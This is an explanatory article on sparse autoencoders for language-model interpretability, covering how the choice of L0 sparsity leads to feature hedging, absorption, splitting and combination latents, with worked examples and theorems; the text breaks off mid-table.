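# The L0 sparsity problem in sparse autoencoders: how a wrong sparsity level merges or splits features

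## Sparse autoencoders and what L0 counts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a long list, and researchers hope each component corresponds to one concept a person can recognise. L0 is the average number of components in the sum, and anyone who trains an SAE has to aim for some L0. Since 2025, researchers have argued that the wrong L0 makes components blend several concepts. This happens when L0 is too low, and also when it is too high, because training then settles on faulty solutions. Most researchers had previously treated the choice of L0 as a matter of convenience.

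### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. A single neuron often fires on inputs that have very little in common, which makes it hard to understand the model by studying its neurons one at a time. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Inception v1, an image classifier, has a neuron that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

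The problem is worse in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a modern language model reads from and adds to, because its coordinates are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that one could multiply such a vector by an invertible matrix, apply the inverse in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

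### Features as directions

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes a concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. An activation vector is then the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate this with the token "Canada", whose vector might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". With made-up strengths:

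$$x_{\text{Canada}} = 3\,f_{\text{country}} + 2\,f_{\text{North America}} + f_{\text{starts with C}} + f_{\text{noun}}$$

The vector for "Mexico" would share three of these terms and lack "starts with C". Each direction puts some weight on many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. That would explain why a single neuron can respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of those that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The features then interfere with one another, because one feature firing looks like a faint firing of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The interference stays tolerable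 as long as few features fire at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features. Of these three quantities, only the number of active features matters for L0.

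Researchers have not settled how much of a real network fits this picture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or the vast majority are. The weak hypothesis is enough for finding a few useful components with an SAE, but reading the whole dictionary as the model's inventory of concepts requires something close to the strong one. There is also no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three, and worked with the idea that a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when the model, the location in the model, the definition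 of a feature and the dataset are specified.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state the task as follows. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of a few unknown feature directions; find a set of vectors in which every unknown direction has a close match. An SAE attempts this with one hidden layer:

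$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $a$ holds the values of the hidden units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these units latents and reserve "feature" for the concepts in the model under study, because the two may not match.

The encoder first subtracts the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which recentres the input around the average activation. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ then gives one latent a score for how far the result points in a particular direction. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each score up or down, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero, so most latents are inactive. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent. Each column is a direction in the activation space, and together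 the columns form the dictionary. The decoder adds up the columns of the active latents, scaled by their values, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. For "Canada", a perfect SAE would have four active latents, with values 3, 2, 1 and 1, whose columns are the four feature directions.

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p$$

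The first term is the squared difference between input and reconstruction; its average over the data is the mean squared error (MSE). The term $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalises activity, and some types of SAE omit it. The term $\mathcal{L}_p$ revives dead latents, which have stopped firing. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures.

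The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and makes no reference to concepts. The case for SAEs rests on the expectation that the best way to minimize this loss is to find the directions the model itself uses. That argument depends mostly on the limit on active latents because, as Gao and colleagues note, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. The results have been encouraging. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that an SAE broke the 512 neurons of the small model above into more than 4,000 components, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

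### Four ways to set L0

For a single input, L0 is the number of non-zero entries in $a$. The L0 of an SAE is the average of this number over many inputs. L0 doesn't depend on how large the non-zero activations are. For example, the activations (0, 2.3, 0, 0, 0.4) have an L0 of 2, and still would if the 0.4 were 40.

L0 is hard to train on directly because a small change in an activation almost never changes the count, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. Early SAEs for language models, including those of Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, therefore penalise the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations (2.7 in the example). Their nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. The L1 penalty silences latents, but it also shrinks the activations of those that should fire, which harms reconstruction. Halving every activation and doubling every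 decoder column also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the trainer has to hold the columns at unit length. The trainer controls L0 only indirectly, by choosing the penalty's coefficient, and sees the resulting L0 after training.

The TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest scores on each input and set the others to zero, which fixes L0 at $k$. The drawback is that a token with little content gets as many latents as one with a lot.

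In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the constraint to the whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of $n$ inputs they keep the $n \times k$ largest activations, so the average is $k$ per input but individual inputs can have more or fewer. In their trained SAEs, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch-wide selection with one fixed threshold for all latents, so that an input's activations don't depend on the other inputs in the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over a number of batches. BatchTopK also allows a fractional L0. For example, a setting of 1.8 on a batch of 500 inputs keeps 900 activations. This makes it convenient for experiments on L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it for most of theirs.

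*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU SAEs, which give every latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. Scores below $\theta$ become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can also remove weak false activations if its bias is lowered, but this shrinks the genuine activations too. The JumpReLU loss adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, so it penalises L0 directly. Because the threshold has no usable gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around it to estimate how changing it would affect the average loss. A threshold settles where the reconstruction benefit of activations right at the threshold equals $\lambda$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a later variant from Anthropic that replaces the exact count with a smooth function, which levels off as an activation grows.

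With JumpReLU, the trainer sets the coefficient of the sparsity penalty, and the resulting L0 depends on the model. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the language model GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, they used 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001.

L0 counts the latents active on an input, while width is the total number of latents in the SAE. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues varied the two separately, using widths from 3,072 to 24,576 and setting $k$, the average number of active latents per input, to 16, 32 or 64. At the largest width and a $k$ of 32, about 0.13% of the latents are active on an average input. Gao and colleagues also set the number of active latents separately from the width when they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

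### Synthetic data with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also train SAEs on artificial activation vectors that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design. They start with a fixed set of feature directions $f_i$, all at right angles to one another. For each input they draw at random which features fire, with a set probability $p_i$ for each feature, and then draw a strength for each one that does. The input is the sum of the results:

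$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i, \qquad m_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and spread of its strength, and $\epsilon_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution.

The features do not fire independently. In real text, "golden retriever" implies "dog", while "dog" and "bird" rarely describe the same thing. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark built on the same principle, describes one way to produce this pattern. It draws a set of correlated normal variables, one per feature, and lets a feature fire when its variable exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the feature's firing probability; for a probability of 0.4, it is about 0.25. The correlations change which features fire together but not how often each one fires.

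The smallest data set in *Sparse but Wrong* has five features in a space of 20 dimensions, each with a firing probability of 0.4. The true L0 of the data is the average number of active features, which is the sum of the probabilities, $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. If the five features fired independently, exactly two would be active on about 35% of inputs, fewer than two on 34% and more than two on 32%. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would then activate the wrong number of latents on most inputs, whereas BatchTopK can use more latents on inputs with more active features and fewer on the rest.

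Now let one feature, $f_0$, have a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, as in the paper's first experiment. If 0.4 is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, $f_0$ and $f_1$ fire together on 25.6% of inputs, compared with 16% if they were independent. $f_1$ fires on 64% of the inputs where $f_0$ fires and 24% of the inputs where it doesn't. With a correlation of −0.4, they fire together on only 6.4% of inputs. The true L0 is 2 whether the features are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated.

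Because the feature directions are known, the ground-truth SAE can also be written by hand. It has one latent per feature, each encoder row and decoder column is the corresponding feature direction, and both biases are zero. The directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, so for the input $1.1 f_0 + 0.9 f_3$, the encoder row for $f_0$ returns exactly 1.1, the row for $f_3$ returns 0.9, and the others return 0. The decoder then rebuilds the input without error. Any trained SAE can be compared with this one, latent by latent.

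Most of the synthetic results come from a larger set, with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations, and firing probabilities that fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11. The stated probabilities add up to only about 9.9, so the 11 was presumably counted from firings in the generated data. *SynthSAEBench* uses up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. At that size the directions have to overlap, as they would in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails on data made to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on such data is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real model.

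### A free choice or a right value

Papers that introduce a new type of SAE usually train it at a range of L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that, for a given width and training method, one typically cannot make an SAE sparser without losing fidelity, and that a better method lowers the whole curve. On such a plot, researchers choose the point on the curve that suits their purpose. One who wants short, readable explanations picks a low L0, one who wants accurate reconstruction picks a higher one, and neither is mistaken. Gao and colleagues cautioned that a better curve is not the end goal, but they also treated sparsity as something to vary.

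Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose paper first appeared in August 2025, dispute this. They argue that L0 has a correct value for a language model, as it does for the synthetic data, though a real model may not have a single true L0. They also argue that an SAE trained at any other value learns different, wrong directions rather than a coarser or finer view of the same features. The five-feature data are the simplest case. The true L0 is 2 and the right dictionary is known, so we can check how training with L0 set to 1.8 changes that dictionary.

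## Merging, splitting, hedging and absorption told apart

A trained dictionary can differ from the correct one in several ways, and the names for these faults overlap. A latent is merged when its decoder column contains parts of several features. Hedging and absorption are processes that produce merged latents, but they have different causes and leave different traces in the weights. "Splitting" has two meanings, only one of which concerns an L0 that is too high.

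One pair of features can illustrate all of this. Let $f_1$ be the general feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the specific feature "short", and let their directions be orthogonal unit vectors. If we ignore everything else about the words, the token "short" has both features, so its activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$, while "snake" has only $f_1$. The right dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short".

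### Hedging

In feature hedging, an SAE that lacks the capacity to represent correlated features separately merges them, which lowers its reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this using an SAE with one latent and data with two features. Both features have a strength of 1, and $f_1$ fires on 25% of inputs. The experiments differ in how often $f_2$ fires with and without $f_1$. In experiments where $f_2$ can fire alone, we can read it as the meaning "short", which the token "brief" also has.

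| Relation between the features | $f_2$ fires when $f_1$ does | $f_2$ fires when $f_1$ doesn't | $f_2$ overall | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 5% | $f_1$ plus about a quarter as much $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 12.5% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | 17.5% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

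With only one latent, the SAE can't represent whether $f_2$ is present on a given input, but it can reduce its error by adding the average amount of $f_2$. In the independent case, this average is 0.2 whether or not the latent fires. The decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, therefore learned $f_2$ with a strength of 0.2, and the latent didn't learn any $f_2$. In the hierarchical case, the average is 0.2 when the latent fires and 0 when it doesn't, so the SAE can reduce its error by adding some $f_2$ only when the latent fires.

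The same reasoning covers all four rows. For a latent that fires exactly when $f_1$ does, and always with the same strength, the amount of $f_2$ that minimises the squared error is

$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

This gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The last value is negative because the decoder bias already supplies 0.2 of $f_2$, which is too much when $f_1$ is present, so the latent subtracts some of it.

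The trained latent in the hierarchical case had slightly more $f_2$ than 0.2, because its encoder had also picked up $f_2$ and the latent activated more strongly on "short" than on "snake". We can check this with an SAE whose encoder and decoder share one unit vector $l$ and whose biases are zero. Its expected error is $E\|x\|^2 - E(x \cdot l)^2$. If $l$ is $f_1$, the SAE misses $f_2$ on the 5% of inputs that contain it, and the error is 0.05. The error is lowest when $l$ points along $f_1 + 0.236 f_2$, where it is about 0.038, almost a quarter lower than with the correct latent. The ratio of 0.236 is close to what the trained SAE learned.

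Chanin and colleagues also calculated the loss for a range of blends of $f_1$ and $f_2$. They did this once for data in which $f_1$ fires alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 10%, and once with these frequencies swapped. In both cases the minimum loss lay between $f_1$ and an equal mixture of the two, and adding a sparsity penalty didn't move it.

A sparsity penalty discourages merging only when merging makes the latent fire more often. In the hierarchical case merging doesn't do this, because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$. With positive correlation, a latent whose encoder includes $f_2$ also fires weakly on "brief". An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the merging in this case, but 0.001 did not. With anti-correlation, the encoder includes a negative amount of $f_2$, which can only make the latent fire less, so a higher penalty does not discourage the merging.

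With a second latent, the SAE learned $f_1$ and $f_2$ perfectly for both kinds of correlated features, even with the low penalty of 0.001. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when the SAE is also short of latents. Too low an L0 has a similar effect because it leaves too few latents active, which leads to merging even in an SAE with a latent for every feature.

### Hedging degree

In a language model we can't compare latents with known features, so Chanin and colleagues look at how the existing latents change when an SAE gets new ones. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, and a new latent then learns that feature, the old latent should lose that part and so change along the new latent's direction.

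They tried this by adding one new latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The new latent learned to fire on CSS links in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most in this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link CSS files. "rel" is the more general concept, like "starts with S" in our pair.

The measure they call hedging degree extends this to many latents. It starts from a trained SAE with $L$ latents and makes two copies. One copy gets $N$ new latents with random starting directions, the other gets none, and both continue training on the same text. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two copies in the decoder column of old latent $i$, with all columns scaled to length one. The hedging degree is

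$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ projects a vector onto the space that the new decoder columns span, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the space that $N$ random directions span. The second term corrects for chance. Chanin and colleagues use $N = 64$, and the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so projecting a change in a random direction onto the space of the new columns would keep about a sixth of its length. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than expected by chance.

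On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 65,536 and found far more hedging in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below, though every SAE hedged to some degree. They also varied L0 from about 5 to 200. Very low values increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than narrow width did. The choice of layer also had little effect. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty suppresses merging between positively correlated features, as it did in the single-latent experiment.

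Hedging degree is poorly suited to testing the claim that L0 is critical, so the weak effect of L0 on it is little evidence against that claim. The procedure adds latents without letting a BatchTopK SAE activate more of them per input. If latents merge features because too few of them can fire at once, adding more wouldn't remove the cause, and the old decoder columns would probably change little. The measure picks up the hedging that extra width can fix. Its values also depend on $N$, rising until about 250 new latents in the SAE that Chanin and colleagues checked, so they are comparable only between SAEs that received the same number of new latents.

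### Absorption

Now suppose the SAE has a latent for each feature. The correct dictionary activates two latents on the token "short". An SAE can activate just one if the latent for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction and the latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The "starts with S" latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it misses some of them, and the words on which it fires don't show which ones.

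They describe the change with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "snake", the general latent has the value 1 and the specific latent 0, whatever $\delta$ is. On "short", the values are $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

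$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction stays exact as $\delta$ rises, but the sum of the two activations on "short" falls from 2 to 1. An L1 penalty on the activations therefore pushes the SAE towards full absorption. L0 falls only when the general latent's activation reaches zero.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data with four features. One general feature fired on 25% of inputs, and the other three fired on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the 5% features could fire only together with the general one, the SAE learned the full absorption pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two features correctly. The hierarchical single-latent experiment used the same frequencies for its pair of features, so an SAE hedges on this pair if it has one latent and absorbs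 if it has two. The correct dictionary has an L0 of 0.30 on this pair, and the absorbing one has an L0 of 0.25.

Absorption doesn't require an explicit sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$, trained on 12 features. Ten of these fired independently, each with probability 0.15. Of the other two, the general feature fired with probability 0.4, and the specific one fired on 60% of the inputs where the general one did. The probabilities add up to a true L0 of 2.14, slightly above $k$. With full absorption, the SAE needs only 1.9 active latents on average, which is below $k$. The experiment shows that BatchTopK SAEs absorb when L0 is a little too low, but not whether they would at the true L0.

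The clean pattern also depends on the features having fixed strengths, because a latent with the direction $f_1 + f_2$ always adds the two in the same proportion. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, the general latent still fired on some inputs that contained both features, but only weakly, which corrected the proportion. Its value was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and zero when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the specific feature fired alone 5% of the time, so the hierarchy doesn't have to be strict.

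The "starts with S" and "short" example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. In one of the layer 3 SAEs, a latent fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. To see how much of "starts with S" this second latent contains, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction separating S-words from other words. The decoder column of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so the two latents contributed about equally along the direction.

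They then checked whether the language model uses this information. Switching off the "short" latent made Gemma much less confident that "short" starts with S. Switching it off had almost no effect if they had already removed the probe direction from it. This is good evidence that the latent carries the spelling information rather than something that resembles it. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones.

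### How hedging and absorption differ

Both processes leave a latent that mixes $f_1$ and $f_2$, so a merged decoder column alone doesn't reveal which one produced it. *Feature Hedging* separates them as follows:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure towards sparsity |
| Latents available | One feature has a latent, the other doesn't | Each feature has a latent |
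| Trace | The general latent contains some $f_2$ in both encoder and decoder | The general latent has a negative amount of $f_2$ in its encoder, and the specific latent has $f_1$ in its decoder |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | Hierarchy |
| Gets worse with | A narrower SAE | A wider SAE |

The last row means changing the width can't fix both hedging and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs show the same conflict. Their loss requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full width. This discourages absorption, because a general latent in the first group can't rely on a specific latent outside it. But the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges.

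Since hedging adds a positive amount of $f_2$ to the general latent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, the two can cancel out. Chanin and colleagues tested this on one general feature with three specific ones, each of which fired on 15% of the inputs where the general one did. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner group's loss, the SAE learned an almost perfect dictionary. When the three specific features fired at different rates (2%, 20% and 50%), no single weight was right for all of them. At the best compromise, the general latent still showed slight hedging with the most frequent feature and slight absorption with the rarest.

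### Two meanings of splitting

Feature splitting originally referred to an effect of SAE width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same small language model, and found that several specific latents in a wide SAE often correspond to one general latent in a narrow one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents with subtler but still interpretable roles. In our pair, a latent for "starts with S" might be replaced by one for capital S and one for lowercase s. Chanin and colleagues found such a split for the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE. They don't consider it a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise and a user may prefer either the split or the unsplit version. They describe absorption as a harmful form of splitting, in which the general latent remains but has arbitrary gaps.

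The claim that too high an L0 splits features concerns something else. Here one feature is rebuilt by several latents firing together, and the width of the SAE can stay the same. Suppose an SAE has two latents with these decoder columns:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(f_1 + f_2), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(f_1 - f_2)$$

On "snake", which contains only $f_1$, the SAE can activate both latents with a value of about 0.71. The parts along $f_2$ cancel and the reconstruction is exact, but neither latent represents "starts with S". Using two active latents for one feature in this way is called splitting across latents, and the SAE can do it only if its L0 allows the extra active latent.

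The two can be distinguished by counting active latents. When a feature splits by width, a word that starts with S activates either the capital or the lowercase latent, so one active latent still covers the feature. When it splits across latents, two or more have to fire at once. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found more of the first kind, splitting into specific latents, at lower L0, whereas splitting across latents requires a high L0.

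### Combination latents

A wide SAE can also learn latents for combinations of features. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that a sparsity penalty encourages this, because when two features often appear together, one latent for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. The SAE may even drop a rare feature to make room for a common combination.

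Till's post gives no frequencies, so the numbers and the calculation here are not Till's. Let $f_1$ fire alone on 40% of inputs, $f_2$ alone on 40%, both on 10% and neither on the remaining 10%, always with a strength of 1. Compare the right dictionary with one that has a third latent for "$f_1$ and $f_2$":

| Input | Frequency | Active latents, right dictionary | Active latents, with combination latent |
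|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$ only | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | 1.0 | 0.9 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the last column. The first latent has encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$ and the second has $f_2 - f_1$, so each fires when its own feature appears alone, and neither fires when both are present. The third has encoder direction $f_1 + f_2$ and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Every reconstruction is exact if the decoder columns are $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$.

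The true L0 of these data is 1.0, yet an SAE with a spare latent reconstructs them perfectly at 0.9. A low error therefore doesn't prove that an SAE's L0 is high enough. The reduction in L0 equals the frequency of the combination, whatever the correlation between the two features. Here they are negatively correlated, since each fires on half the inputs and they coincide on only 10%, while independent features would coincide on 25%.

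*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested Till's argument on data in which each input combined one feature from each of two sets, like a colour and a shape. With two features in each set, the SAEs mostly learned the four pairs instead of the four features, across a wide range of learning rates and penalties. The SAEs still didn't find the true features reliably when 75% of inputs contained a single feature, which weakens the objection that pairs are the natural unit of data in which features never appear alone.

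Small examples like these probably exaggerate the problem. Two sets of two features give four features and four pairs with one feature from each set, but two sets of ten give 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair is much rarer than the features in it. The same post predicts that SAEs will learn the true features when the sets are large, but didn't test this. Variation in the features' strengths doesn't stop SAEs from learning pairs, however. A single combination latent can't change the proportions of its parts, but Till expected that a wide enough SAE might learn several such latents for different proportions. In the toy-model experiments, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features varied independently than when they rose and fell together.

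If Till is right, some of the splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw also comes from SAEs learning latents for combinations of features. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. The one with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs get closer to the model's true features, which are even more specific. Till thinks that the model may instead have separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for each subject, and that the wide SAE has latents for their most common combinations. The latents look the same on either account, but the true L0 differs, because "the" in topology counts as three features on Till's account and one on the other.

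## Why too low an L0 merges features

Lowering L0 changes the dictionary as well as silencing latents. When a feature is present but the L0 limit keeps its latent from firing, the reconstruction lacks that feature and the error rises. A latent that does fire can recover part of the missing feature if its decoder column points slightly towards it. Training tilts the columns this way because doing so reduces the error. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, which accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, rejects the usual picture that a lower L0 only silences the weakest latents and leaves the dictionary as it was.

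### Two features, one active latent

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors that have a strength of 1 whenever they appear. The SAE has two latents and no biases, and each latent uses the same direction in its encoder and decoder (a tied SAE). On each input, only the latent with the larger activation may fire. Suppose that $f_1$ appears alone on 30% of inputs, $f_2$ alone on 30%, both on 30% and neither on the remaining 10%. The true L0 is then 1.2, slightly above the SAE's limit of 1.

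With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs an input perfectly if it contains a single feature. If it contains both, the SAE reconstructs one and misses the other, which gives a squared error of 1. Now leave the second latent at $f_2$ and turn the first by about 32 degrees, so that it points along $f_1 + 0.618 f_2$:

| Input | Probability | Error, correct dictionary | Error, first latent tilted |
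|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.276 |
| $f_2$ alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1 | 0.106 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.30 | 0.115 |

The tilted latent reconstructs $f_1$ alone less well, but it reconstructs the pair so much better that the expected error falls by more than 60%. No other choice of two directions gives a lower expected error on these data.

A much smaller tilt also reduces the overall error. If the first latent points along $f_1 + 0.1 f_2$, the error on $f_1$ alone rises from 0 to 0.01, while the error on the pair falls from 1 to 0.80. The increase grows with the square of the tilt and the decrease grows in proportion to the tilt, so the decrease is always larger for a small enough tilt.

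### Theorem F.1

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this effect. Theorem F.1 covers the setting above with arbitrary probabilities $P_1$ for $f_1$ alone, $P_2$ for $f_2$ alone and $P_{12}$ for both. They show that if the SAE can fire only one latent per input and the true L0 is above 1, the dictionary with the lowest expected error has latents that mix the two features.

The proof keeps the second latent at $f_2$ and gives the first the direction $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$, scaled to length one. The correct dictionary has $\alpha = 1$. When both features have a strength of 1 and the first latent fires on the pair, the expected error is

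$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error on inputs with $f_1$ alone. The second is the error on inputs with both features, which is zero for an equal mixture, $\alpha = 0.5$. In the proof's numerical example, $P_1$ and $P_{12}$ are both 0.4 and $P_2$ is zero. The expected error is 0.4 for the correct dictionary and 0.154 for a mixture with $\alpha = 0.6$.

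This example holds one latent fixed, so it doesn't find the best dictionary. Because $f_2$ never appears alone, a latent along $f_2$ is useless once the first latent represents the pair. If the second latent instead points along $f_1 + f_2$ and the first stays at $f_1$, the SAE reconstructs every input exactly with one active latent. The theorem's conclusion still holds, since the best dictionary contains a latent that mixes the two features. However, that latent is a combination latent rather than a tilted one, and the other latent represents $f_1$ alone.

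A combination latent is less useful when $f_2$ does appear alone. With all three probabilities at 0.3, a dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ has an expected error of 0.15, which is lower than the correct dictionary's 0.30 but higher than the 0.115 from tilting.

The proof's general comparison also covers only the correct dictionary and the equal mixture, and the equal mixture has the lower loss only if $P_{12}$ is greater than half of $P_1$. When the two features fire together less often, the loss is lowest with a smaller tilt toward $f_2$. If $P_1$ is 0.3 and $P_{12}$ is 0.03, the formula above is minimized when the first latent points roughly along $f_1 + 0.1 f_2$.

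### Theorem F.2

The second theorem deals with any number of features and any $K$, the number of latents that may fire per input. It concerns small changes to the correct dictionary, so it doesn't depend on finding the best one. Take two features $f_i$ and $f_j$, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ on a given input, and tilt only latent $i$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

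All other latents stay correct. The effect on the error depends on which latents fire:

| Input | Error along $f_i$ and $f_j$ that depends on the tilt | Slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent $i$ fires; feature $j$ is present but its latent doesn't fire | $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | $-2m_i m_j$ |
| Both latents fire | $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2 + m_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
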